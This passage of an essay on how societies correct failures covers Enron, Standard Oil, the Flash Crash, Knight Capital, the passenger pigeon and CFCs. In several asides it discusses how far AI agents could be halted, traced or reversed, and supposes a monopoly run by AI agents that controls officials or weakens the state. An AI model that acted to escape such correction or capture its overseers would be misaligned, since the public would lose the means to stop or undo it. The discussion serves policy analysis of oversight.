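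John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in 2012 that investors are scattered and poorly organized, unlike the financial industry, so serious reform can pass only when a crisis has roused the public. Banner's history supports him, because opposition to regulation returns when prices recover. The complaint about old ideas is also weak by itself. The drafters of 1933 had proposals ready too, and a legislature with eight months to act will do better with a plan already worked out. But none of this answers Romano's point about evidence. Her suggestion that such laws expire and be reviewed would still let legislators act in a crisis, and it would give them a second chance to diagnose the problem.

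Other critics think private actors correct most problems themselves. Hail and colleagues open their paper with a remark by the writer John Tamny that regulators always arrive late to problems that are "invariably fixed by market competition". Enron's collapse partly supports his view. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and a reporter at *Fortune* were questioning its accounts months before the SEC opened an inquiry. WorldCom's own internal auditors uncovered its fraud. Both companies were bankrupt before Sarbanes-Oxley became law. Whistleblowers also warned the SEC repeatedly about the financier Bernard Madoff, but it took a serious interest only after the markets had forced him to liquidate his funds in 2008.

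Private correction can work well for long periods. Toms reports that in the century after the South Sea Bubble, shareholders in most British companies could inspect the books, and that those who lost money in the East London Water Works in 1807 recovered all of it through the courts. The arrangement broke down when railways and banks drew in many middle-class investors who could not supervise complicated businesses. After the finance house Overend Gurney failed in 1866, William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, refused to prosecute its directors because he thought prosecution would weaken shareholders' sense of responsibility. The shareholders prosecuted privately and lost. In 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed after its directors hid bad loans, and Parliament then required banks to publish audited balance sheets.

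Private critics were often the first to detect a fraud, so a good correction loop needs them. These critics also depended on earlier laws. The shareholders of 1807 could enforce their rights in court, and Enron's critics used reports that the Exchange Act required the company to file. Competition removed Enron from the market but did not restore its employees' pensions.

### How the two cases fare on the five tests

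| Test | The crash and Depression in the United States | Enron and WorldCom |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | No. A slump of similar depth helped to end German democracy | Yes. Investors and employees suffered heavily, but the economy kept growing |
| Reversible | For the economy, within about a decade. For many savers, never | For the economy, yes. For employees with retirement savings in company shares, mostly no |
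| Visible | The crash at once, the banks' selling practices after years | After about four years at Enron |
| Corrected before a worse one | No. The bank panics came before any of the laws | Partly |
| Leaves the corrector intact | Yes. Congress added the SEC | Yes |

The Depression fails the fourth test because the bank panics did more harm than the crash and began within a year of it, two and a half years before Congress legislated. The correction then held for a long time. In 2008, there were few runs by insured depositors. The worst runs struck investment banks and money market funds, which did the work of banks but had no deposit insurance.

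How Enron fares on that test depends on what counts as a failure of the same kind. No American accounting fraud of the next few years matched WorldCom's. But Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, also used accounting to hide its debts before its far larger bankruptcy in September 2008. Hail and colleagues describe how it repeatedly recorded short-term loans as sales and used the cash to pay down other debts before reporting to investors. Lehman's executives had certified its accounts, as Sarbanes-Oxley required, and its auditor had confirmed that the transactions complied with the accounting rules.

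## Monopoly: the four decades before Standard Oil was broken up

Congress responded to the crash of 1929 within 43 months and to Enron's collapse within 8 months. Monopoly took far longer to correct. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company in Ohio in 1870. By the end of the decade it controlled about nine-tenths of American oil refining, but the Supreme Court did not order its breakup until 1911. Even so, the country kept a growing oil industry and a government able to regulate it.

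### How Standard Oil gained control of refining

In its early decades Standard mainly sold kerosene for lamps. Refineries were cheap to build and competition was fierce. *Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee 1958) puts Standard's share of refining in 1870 at 10 percent, while *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux 2019) puts its share of the industry at about 4 percent. Refiners tried to fix prices, but their agreements kept collapsing.

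The railroads that carried the oil had the same trouble with each other. In 1871 they and a few refiners set up the South Improvement Company, which was to divide the oil traffic among the railroads. In return, its member refiners would receive a rebate on their own shipments and a "drawback", a payment on every barrel a competitor shipped. If freight cost $1 a barrel and the rebate and drawback were 40 cents each (invented figures), a member would pay 60 cents to ship a barrel. A competitor would pay the full dollar, and the railroad would pass 40 cents of it to the member.

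Oil producers opposed the scheme so violently that the railroads never put it into effect, and Pennsylvania canceled the company's charter. But for several months the other Cleveland refiners had expected the scheme to ruin them, and Rockefeller used that time to buy them out. The government later alleged that by 1872 he had acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries. The authorities had stopped the scheme quickly, but they did not undo the purchases its threat had made possible. Standard was now large enough to demand its own rebates, which it used to acquire most of the remaining refiners.

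| Date | Step | Years since founding |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Rockefeller and his partners found Standard Oil | 0 |
| 1879 | Standard and allied firms refine 90 to 95 percent of American oil | 9 |
| January 1882 | Owners of some forty companies form the Standard Oil Trust | 12 |
| July 2, 1890 | Sherman Antitrust Act | 20 |
| March 2, 1892 | Ohio's supreme court orders Standard out of the trust | 22 |
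| January 1899 | Standard reorganizes as a New Jersey holding company | 29 |
| November 15, 1906 | The federal government sues | 36 |
| November 20, 1909 | A federal circuit court orders the breakup | 39 |
| May 15, 1911 | The Supreme Court upholds the order | 41 |

### Two decades of weak enforcement

Ohio, like most states, did not allow one corporation to own shares in another. Standard's lawyers got around this with the trust of 1882. Shareholders in the companies gave their shares to nine trustees in exchange for certificates, and the trustees ran the companies as one business. Producers of whisky, sugar, lead and cottonseed oil copied the arrangement, and "trust" became the popular word for any very large company.

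David Watson, Ohio's attorney general, sued to revoke the charter of Standard's Ohio company. He won in 1892, but the court ordered the company to leave the trust instead of revoking its charter. The federal government later called the dissolution that followed a sham. According to its complaint, the trustees controlled 84 companies and transferred the shares of 64 of them to the other 20, which they still controlled. Ohio began contempt proceedings in 1897. By then New Jersey had changed its law to let corporations own other corporations, and in 1899 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey took over the shares of the other Standard companies.

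The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited combinations "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolize trade between the states. For years it did little against companies like Standard. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to undo a merger that had brought almost all American sugar refining under one company. As Lamoreaux explains, judges feared that treating corporations as a matter of interstate commerce would end the states' authority over them. Between 1896 and 1904 about 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations. About a third of them started with more than 70 percent of their markets.

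Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued Standard in 1906. The evidence filled about 12,000 printed pages and covered nearly forty years of business. In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the rule of reason, under which size alone did not make a company illegal. The justices presumed that the owners meant to monopolize because they had combined so many companies in one. They found this confirmed by Standard's takeovers, its control of transport and its division of the country into sales districts with one Standard company in each.

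### Why the country could wait

The price of refined oil fell during the 1870s from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10, much faster than prices in general, and then stayed roughly flat, adjusted for inflation, into the next century. Standard became a monopoly while its product was getting cheaper. People at the time attributed the drop to the flood of crude oil from new wells. The gap between the prices of crude and refined oil also narrowed by about half, but only in the 1870s. Standard made most of its improvements in refining and pipelines later, when the gap had stopped narrowing, which suggests that it kept much of the savings.

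The harm was mainly lost money and lost competition. Households probably paid more for kerosene than they would have in a competitive market, and refiners sold their businesses for less than they thought they were worth. Standard closed at least 75 of the refineries it acquired. This harm was real, but it did not threaten the country's ability to recover.

The harms also did not keep growing, unlike the worst possible loss in the deadline calculation above, which doubles every few months until society can no longer absorb it. Standard already had about nine-tenths of refining in 1879, so its share had little room to grow. Each further year of delay cost the public roughly another year of high prices, which added up to a large total over three decades, but the thirtieth year was not much more dangerous than the tenth.

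### Did Standard use predatory pricing?

A predatory price is a price below cost that a firm charges to drive out competitors so that it can charge more afterward. The journalist Ida Tarbell made the practice famous in her history of Standard Oil (1904). In one of her examples, Standard's agents wrote to dealers in South Bend, Washington, warning that if another carload of a competitor's oil arrived, it would have to sell at half its cost.

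McGee, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that such a policy would have been foolish. A firm with 75 percent of a market sells three times as much as all its competitors together, so if its costs are the same as theirs and it sells below cost, it loses three times as much as they do. They can close until the price recovers, and if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy the refinery and restart it. Buying the competitors is cheaper, because the monopoly profits then begin at once. McGee searched the trial evidence and reported that he could not find a refiner that Standard had forced out by cutting prices, though he did find that Standard had acquired 123 refineries.

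In *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (2012), the legal scholar Christopher Leslie objects that McGee claimed more than he had proved. To show that Standard never sold below cost, McGee would have had to compare its prices with its costs, and he didn't. Leslie also complains that McGee dismissed testimony too easily. For example, a former employee said that a year of price war had driven an oil dealer in Paris, Illinois, out of business. A current employee denied it, and McGee didn't pursue it further.

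Leslie also overclaims when he writes that the Supreme Court found Standard guilty of predatory pricing. The words he quotes about "local price cutting" come from the Court's summary of the government's accusations. The Court did not include price cutting among its reasons for confirming Standard's intent to monopolize.

McGee's calculation also leaves out the value of a threat. Standard sold in hundreds of towns, so a costly price war in one could have frightened dealers in many others. If the dealers in South Bend believed Standard's letter, the threat would have cost it nothing. McGee is more convincing on the larger point that Standard grew mainly by buying its competitors. But this does not show that consumers were unharmed, since in his own account the buyer pays for the competitors out of future monopoly profits, which come from customers. He also set aside the railroad rebates, although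 they may best explain why so many refiners sold their businesses cheaply.

McGee's contested reading of Standard Oil's history weakened the law against predatory pricing, one of the rules that came out of the monopoly. In 1986 the Supreme Court cited McGee, among others, for the view that firms rarely try predatory pricing and even more rarely succeed. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, describe McGee's article as a foundation of the Court's position. Leslie reports that after the decision, most companies that sued over predatory pricing lost before trial.

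### Had competitors already solved the problem?

By 1911 Standard was less dominant than it had been when Ohio sued it. The fields of Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California produced 7 percent of American crude oil in 1899 and almost two-thirds in 1909. Standard could not control the pipelines there as it had in the East, and companies such as Gulf and the Texas Company built their own. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, reports that Standard's share of refining capacity fell from 82 to 64 percent in the first twelve years of the century. Its share of sales fell fastest in fuel oil.

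| Product | Standard's share in 1899 | Average share, 1906–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Kerosene | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline | 85% | 66% |
| Fuel oil | 85% | 31% |

Crandall concludes that the breakup came too late to matter. He estimated, for the years 1889 to 1917,

crude oil output or price = f(national income, cars, electricity output, time trends, whether the year came after 1911)

and found no significant effect of the breakup on price. If anything, output was slightly lower afterward. Kerosene sold for 9.5 cents a gallon in 1909, 6 cents in 1911 and about 9 cents from 1913 to 1917. The former Standard companies' share of refining fell by 2.7 percent a year after the breakup, compared with 2.0 percent before.

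His statistical test is weak because it covers only six years after the breakup, about half of them during the First World War, and measures crude oil, although Standard's monopoly was in refining. Still, the market shares leave little doubt that competition was returning before the Court ruled.

Both the market and state law contributed to this. Texas enforced its antitrust and corporation laws in a way that restrained Standard in the new fields. Pratt (1980), in *The Petroleum Industry in Transition*, argues that this hastened the growth of Gulf and the Texas Company, though he considers the benefit largely accidental. The state's first antitrust law, passed in 1889, was aimed mainly at railroads, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Antitrust and Texas politics*.

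### Dividing the company without stopping the oil

The breakup was easier than it sounds because Standard was already a collection of companies. The New Jersey company had to give its shares in the others to its own shareholders, but nobody had to cut a pipeline or split a refinery. Counts of the resulting companies range from 34 to 38, and ten of them were refiners.

The U.S. Supreme Court took care not to disrupt the oil supply. The lower court had allowed thirty days for the breakup, and the justices extended this to at least six months. They also worried about a provision that barred Standard's companies from interstate trade until the breakup was complete, because a sudden halt could seriously injure the public.

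Some of the new companies were badly equipped, such as Standard of Kansas, which had a refinery but no pipelines. Yet the combined value of the companies' shares rose strongly in 1912, so investors clearly did not think the breakup had ruined the business. They may also have thought the breakup left much of the market power in place, since the refiners operated in different regions and at first had the same owners.

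### A state stronger than the firm

Standard tried to influence the people who could correct it. It gave $250,000 to a fund run by Marcus Hanna, the Republican boss in Ohio, to defeat the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. Hanna had earlier warned Watson, a fellow Republican who hoped for promotion, that his lawsuit was "a great mistake". A later attorney general said that Watson had also been offered bribes, but this is hard to verify. Ohio's legislature investigated a charge that Standard had bribed its members to give a US Senate seat to the company treasurer's father, but the results were inconclusive.

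Watson went ahead anyway, and ten years after Standard's gift a Republican president's administration sued the company. This happened partly because Standard faced many correctors at once. It could pressure an official in Ohio, but Texas had its own attorney general, and federal judges held office for life. Its opponents also had money and votes. Oil producers had defeated the South Improvement scheme, and independent refiners pressed state legislatures for laws against selective price cuts.

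Public investigations and the press supported each other. Tarbell drew on testimony that state investigators had collected. Even the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, which criticizes the federal case, credits her articles with doing much to prompt the lawsuits. The federal Bureau of Corporations then reported that Standard was still receiving what amounted to rebates long after Congress had banned them in 1887, and Congress closed the loophole. Investigators could find letters and witnesses because people had made Standard's decisions. They may not find such evidence when algorithms set prices.

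Ohio's case against Standard Oil shows how the correction could have failed. The state won, but Standard escaped the judgment by moving to New Jersey. It could not escape the federal government in the same way because its wells, pipelines and customers were in the United States, and it could hardly defy American courts because it relied on them to protect its property. Without an authority above the states, the monopoly might have survived every judgment against it.

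A narrower reading of the Sherman Act could have protected Standard Oil's monopoly. Standard's lawyers argued that the Act covered only the unlawful means of gaining a monopoly, not the monopoly itself. The government replied that, under that reading, a firm could break the law until it controlled an industry, stop, and be "beyond the reach of the law". The Court sided with the government.

Standard's monopoly would also have been impossible to correct if the company had controlled the officials and judges in Washington, because no one would have ordered the breakup. The same would have been true if the country's oil had depended on a single operation that nobody else could run, because no one would have dared to enforce the order. The same conditions would protect a monopoly run by AI agents, particularly if AI had also weakened the state.

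### How Standard Oil fares on the five tests

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Bounded | Yes. The harm was mostly financial and largely confined to one industry |
| Reversible | For the market, yes. For many of the refiners who sold or closed, no |
| Visible | Yes. The public knew of the railroad scheme by 1872, though many of Standard's later mergers were secret |
| Corrected before a worse one | Partly. Competition returned to oil, but similar combinations had spread to other industries |
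| Leaves the corrector intact | Yes. Federal power over large companies grew |

Few of the combinations formed during the long delay dominated their industries as Standard had. The Court broke up the American Tobacco Company in the same month as Standard. Congress did not write more specific rules until 1914, when the Clayton Act prohibited particular practices, including predatory price discrimination. Congress also created the Federal Trade Commission that year to enforce the distinction between efficiency and exclusion. This was 42 years after the railroad scheme that let Rockefeller buy Cleveland's refineries.

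## Failure at machine speed: the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

The United States could wait four decades to break up Standard Oil because the harm grew slowly. In an automated market, a failure can be over before regulators learn of it. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The programs involved were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they traded with each other faster than people could follow.

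### Thirty-six minutes on May 6, 2010

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000, and it traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

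Share prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had arrived.

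High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought some of the contracts at first but soon began to sell, largely to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

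At that moment an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard was designed to act when waiting orders would push the price beyond a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. Trading then reopened with an auction, and the price began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' own automatic pauses stopped so many of them at once that few real buyers remained. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", token prices such as one cent that market makers posted only because exchange rules required them to quote a price. The consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange had put Accenture into a reserve mode under its own rules, but orders went to other venues that had not done so. Apple briefly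 traded at almost $100,000 a share.

At 2:40, the Dow was 3.9 percent below the previous day's close, according to SEC slides (2010). Minutes later it was 9.2 percent below, and by 3:00 it was 5 percent below. The E-mini had regained nearly all of its sudden loss by 3:08. None of the market-wide circuit breakers, which were meant to stop all trading in a severe fall, had tripped.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, canceled trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not. They acted under their "clearly erroneous" rules, which let an exchange undo a trade at an obviously mistaken price. The exchanges and FINRA canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, about 0.3 percent of the 7.1 million trades between 2:40 and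 3:00.

Canceling trades can also hurt traders who bought during the crash. Suppose a trader buys a share at $15 during the crash and resells it at $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she owes a share she no longer has and must buy one at $40. Traders who fear this may stop buying when buyers are scarcest. Many people interviewed for the joint report complained about how the exchanges chose the 60 percent limit.

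### The dispute over the cause

The joint report attributed the crash to the large sell order, which arrived when traders were nervous and buyers were few. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the same market in *The Flash Crash*, using CME records that identified the account behind every trade. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes on May 6 as they had on the previous three days, while slower intermediaries, whom they called market makers, changed their behavior during the crash. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the 75,000-contract sell order.

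So the market could have failed without the fast traders malfunctioning. But in a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of others. Their work supports the official account but is not independent of it, since the joint report drew on their preliminary analysis and several of them had worked for the CFTC.

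In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen point to the links between markets. Traders normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which keeps prices aligned across venues. If they stop, a large seller can deal only with the buyers in one venue. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they report what they call suggestive evidence: prices moved out of line just before the crash, and the stocks in which this happened first were the first to fall.

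In 2015 the American government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a draft also titled *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that he did. They tested whether an excess of sell orders far from the current price, where Sarao placed his, predicted later price movements and found little or no effect. In their simulation, a large sell order in the conditions of that afternoon could produce such a crash without Sarao's orders.

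They also found that reports of some trades reached the market increasingly late from about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterward. The CME pause came at almost the same time, so they could not tell which of the two had brought the buyers back, or whether the recovery needed both.

As Aldrich and colleagues point out, nobody can rerun the day or inspect all the programs that were trading. Most of these accounts are also compatible, since a large order can start a fall that thin buying and broken links between markets then make worse. The dispute matters more for assigning blame than for preventing another crash, because a limit on how far a price can fall works no matter who started the fall.

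### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of American share trading. Its router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching on this function, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server the signal started the old function, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending orders.

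In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* against Knight. That is roughly 19,000 trades for each order. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error and referred to the router, but according to the SEC nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. Once trading began, staff searched for the fault while the router kept running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function there too. Knight also had a tool for monitoring risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case,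 notes that it was not connected to the system that sent orders. The tool therefore could not stop the router when Knight exceeded its financial limits.

Knight ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and its share price fell by about three-quarters in two days. On August 6 a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company. One of them, the trading firm Getco, merged with Knight the following July.

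### Why one loss was reversible and the other was not

Most investors recovered from the Flash Crash because prices did, and a person who held Accenture shares throughout lost almost nothing. Cancelling trades mattered mainly to people who had traded at absurd prices. Knight's trades, by contrast, had pushed some prices up and others down, so it had paid too much for some shares and sold others for too little. The return to normal prices, which had helped investors in 2010, made Knight's loss permanent.

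The exchanges could not do much for Knight either. After the Flash Crash they had adopted fixed standards for canceling trades. When a mistake affected many stocks at once, they would cancel only trades at least 30 percent away from a reference price. Few of Knight's trades met this standard, and the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six stocks.

Refusing to cancel these trades was harsh on Knight but defensible. The people who traded with Knight had done so honestly and at plausible prices, and cancellation would have shifted much of the loss to them. A brokerage that could count on cancellation would also have less reason to test its software. Knight's own capital and its new investors covered the loss, so the failure did not spread.

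### How long the correction took

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Working | Months from crash to working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single stocks | May 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | 1 |
| Fixed standards for canceling trades | June 2010 | September 2010 | September 2010 | 4 |
| Market access rule | January 2010 | November 2010 | July 2011 | 14 |
| Limit up-limit down | April 2011 | May 2012 | April 2013 | 35 |
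| Consolidated audit trail | May 2010 | July 2012 | June 2020 | 121 |

The SEC acted before its investigation was finished. Two weeks after the crash, its chair told Congress that the agency was already working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual stocks. The SEC approved the pauses on June 10, 35 days after the crash, and the joint report followed on September 30. Under the new rule, if a stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every American exchange for the next five. This addressed the problem in Accenture, where a halt at one exchange had sent orders to others.

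Limit up-limit down replaced these pauses with a price band around the recent average. If a large company's shares had averaged $40 and the band was 5 percent, nobody could trade them below $38 or above $42. If the price stayed at a limit for 15 seconds, trading paused. The band prevented most absurd trades, so fewer needed canceling afterward.

The market access rule required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached an exchange. The SEC had proposed it months before the Flash Crash, so it was not a response to the crash. The rule had applied to Knight for a year when the firm's router failed, but it achieved little because Knight had not complied. Knight paid a $12 million fine in October 2013, in what the law firm Seward & Kissel described as the first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so the loss was the stronger warning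 to other brokers.

The consolidated audit trail is a single database that follows each order for American shares and options from creation to execution, across all venues. Investigators in 2010 had to assemble records from many separate systems. Exchanges, brokers and regulators argued for years over the database's cost and security, and brokers began reporting to it only in June 2020. Regulators therefore waited ten years for a reliable way to find out who had caused a crash, although they had a way to stop one in a single stock within weeks.

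All these rules came too late for the crash that prompted them. A safeguard that the CME had already installed stopped the fall in the E-mini. When a market fails at machine speed, only rules already in place can limit that failure, though the correction loop can prepare the market for the next one.

### What made these failures correctable, and whether AI agents have it

These failures were survivable partly because a central venue could halt trading, exchanges could reverse recorded trades, regulators could identify the participants, and people were willing to buy. AI agents acting across the open internet have at best a partial equivalent of each of these features.

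The CME could stop every trade in the E-mini at once because the contract traded nowhere else. Agents on the open internet are more like Accenture's shares, since stopping them in one place leaves them free to act in another. A company that provides an AI model can cut off a customer, a cloud provider can close an account, and a payment network can refuse a transaction, but each can stop only the agents that depend on its service. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer may need few of these services. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that some European legal experts want kill switches or circuit breakers for multi-agent AI systems. A company that ran a closed marketplace for agents could install one, but nobody can do so for the internet as a whole.

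Exchanges could cancel trades on the evening of May 6 because shares and money did not change hands until three business days after a trade. Similarly, banks can often reverse card payments made by agents, but most cryptocurrency payments are final. Much of what agents do, such as leaking a password or deleting a file that had no backup, cannot be undone by reversing a transaction.

Trading in the E-mini was anonymous to the public but not to the CFTC, which could obtain the account behind every trade, yet the government still took five years to charge Sarao. No comparable register exists for AI agents, and a website often cannot tell whether a visitor is an agent, let alone who is responsible for it. The verifiable credentials that Tomašev and colleagues propose would help, but only where agents had to carry them. Incident reports could fill part of the gap, but Fernández Ashman and colleagues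 found that the European Commission's draft guidelines for reporting serious AI incidents assumed that a single system was at fault. That assumption would poorly fit an agent version of the Flash Crash, in which many programs each did roughly what their owners wanted. The drafts also gave outside researchers and users no structured way to report what they had seen.

Prices recovered in 2010 because enough buyers knew that Accenture was worth more than a cent. Some of them used programs, but the programs relied on people's judgment of what a company could earn. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the likelihood of a flash crash depended on the ratio of fast traders, who use up the available orders, to slower traders who care about a share's underlying value. Knight survived because outside investors judged the firm worth saving. Where agents trade things that people understand, such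 as holiday lodging, people can still step in when a price becomes absurd. This would be harder in a market where agents sold each other services no person used, for a currency no person held. If most of the agents ran on the same model, they might all stop buying at the same moment.

### How the two cases fare on the five tests

| Test | The Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Yes. The Dow fell about 9 percent at worst and soon recovered | Yes. Most of the loss fell on one firm |
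| Reversible | For most shareholders, within the hour. For many who sold during the crash, no | For the market, yes. For Knight's shareholders, mostly no |
| Visible | The fall at once, its cause only in part | Yes, though Knight missed the warnings and needed 45 minutes to stop the router |
| Corrected before a worse one | Mostly. Later flash crashes did less damage | Partly. The rule existed, but Knight had not complied |
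| Leaves the corrector intact | Yes | Yes |

The Flash Crash passes the boundedness test partly by luck. It began about an hour and a quarter before the market closed, which left time for prices to recover. If it had started five minutes before the close, some of the day's lowest prices could have become closing prices. Lenders use closing prices to decide whether borrowers must put up more money, so the crash could have forced further sales the next morning.

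Flash crashes continued after 2010. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 automatic pauses interrupted trading in more than 450 stocks and funds. Some of the pauses added to the confusion, because traders could not work out what a fund was worth while trading in the shares it held was stopped. The exchanges then revised the rules again, which they could do because the market was still working.

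## The passenger pigeon and the ozone layer: correction too late and in time

Regulators who acted too late to prevent one flash crash could still prepare for the next, because the market survived. Commercial hunters in America wiped out the passenger pigeon before any effective law protected it, which left no trade to regulate. Several decades later, while the ozone layer could still recover, governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying it. The two cases help show when a society can safely learn from its mistakes.

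### How a national market emptied the sky

The passenger pigeon was a North American bird that traveled and nested in enormous flocks. A. W. Schorger, who published a history of the species in 1955, estimated that 3 to 5 billion of them were alive when Europeans arrived. Such figures rest on travelers' guesses. The ornithologist Alexander Wilson, who watched a flock pass in Kentucky in about 1810, assumed that it was a mile wide, flew a mile a minute for four hours and held three birds per square yard. From this he calculated that the flock held 2.2 billion pigeons. If he had assumed one bird per square yard, he would have calculated about 740 million.

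People had always hunted the pigeons, but the flocks moved unpredictably and dead birds soon spoiled, so one district could kill and eat only so many. Railways and the telegraph removed that limit. From the 1850s, professional netters followed the flocks around the country, learning of nestings by telegraph and arriving by train. The birds went back in barrels of ice to Chicago or New York, where they sold for a few cents each.

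Schorger estimated that the largest recorded nesting, in Wisconsin in 1871, held 136 million birds across 850 square miles. In 1878, netters shipped more than a million birds from one of the last great nestings, near Petoskey, Michigan. By the mid-1880s the large nestings had ended. Hunters shot the last well-documented wild birds around 1900, and the last captive bird, a female named Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo on September 1, 1914.

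A rough calculation shows how little time this left for legislation. If the 136 million birds of 1871 had dwindled to 3,000 twenty years later, the population would have halved about every 15 months. A legislature that met every two years, as many did, would have found only a third as many birds at each session as at the one before. The figure of 3,000 is a guess, and the decline was probably uneven, but a much larger guess would not change the result much.

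Economists call it a market failure when prices leave out a cost and trade therefore does more harm than necessary. The price of a pigeon left out the cost of depleting the flocks. In an invented example, a netter can sell a pigeon today for 5 cents or spare it, which would add 10 cents' worth of birds to next year's flocks. Sparing it is better for the trade as a whole. But if he is one of 1,000 netters, his share of the 10 cents is a hundredth of a cent, and somebody else will probably kill the bird tomorrow anyway.

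Scarcity usually protects an animal by making it harder to find, but passenger pigeons nested in dense colonies, so netters who learned of a colony by telegraph could still fill their nets when few colonies remained. Many colonies raised few replacements because a female usually laid one egg per nesting and the netters took both adults and young. Forest clearing also harmed the pigeons, though biologists still disagree about how much, and about whether the species could breed in small flocks at all. If it could not, extinction was inevitable while thousands of birds were still alive.

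### Where the correction loop failed

In 1857 a committee of the Ohio senate considered a bill to protect the bird and reported that "the passenger pigeon needs no protection", reasoning that no ordinary destruction could reduce such numbers. Many people who later saw fewer pigeons assumed that the flocks had gone to another state, or to Canada or South America, which was a natural mistake because the birds had always come and gone unpredictably.

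Early laws sometimes served the pigeon trade. An 1848 Massachusetts law punished people who frightened pigeons away from the nets. Michigan forbade netting close to nesting sites, but a party of sportsmen who went to Petoskey in 1878 to enforce the rule achieved little against hundreds of netters. By the time Michigan's legislature considered a ten-year ban on killing pigeons in 1897, almost none were left.

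Each state's law also applied only within its borders. A dealer in Chicago could sell birds that a netter had killed illegally in Michigan, much as Standard Oil escaped Ohio's judgment by moving to New Jersey. Congress closed this gap with the Lacey Act of May 25, 1900, which made it a federal offense to ship game killed in violation of state law across state lines. Its sponsor, John Lacey of Iowa, spoke of the wild pigeon as already vanished.

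The law addressed the right problem in the trade. Together with the later migratory bird treaty between the United States and Britain, which acted for Canada, it helped other species such as egrets, but no law could bring back the pigeon. Captive flocks dwindled, and from 1909 to 1912 ornithologists offered a $1,500 reward for a nest, which nobody could claim. Some geneticists now hope to edit a related pigeon until it resembles the lost one, though this would produce a substitute rather than the original species.

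### A warning before the damage

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, began as a safety improvement. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foams.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases went after use. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. There the same light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O3) in two steps:

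Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

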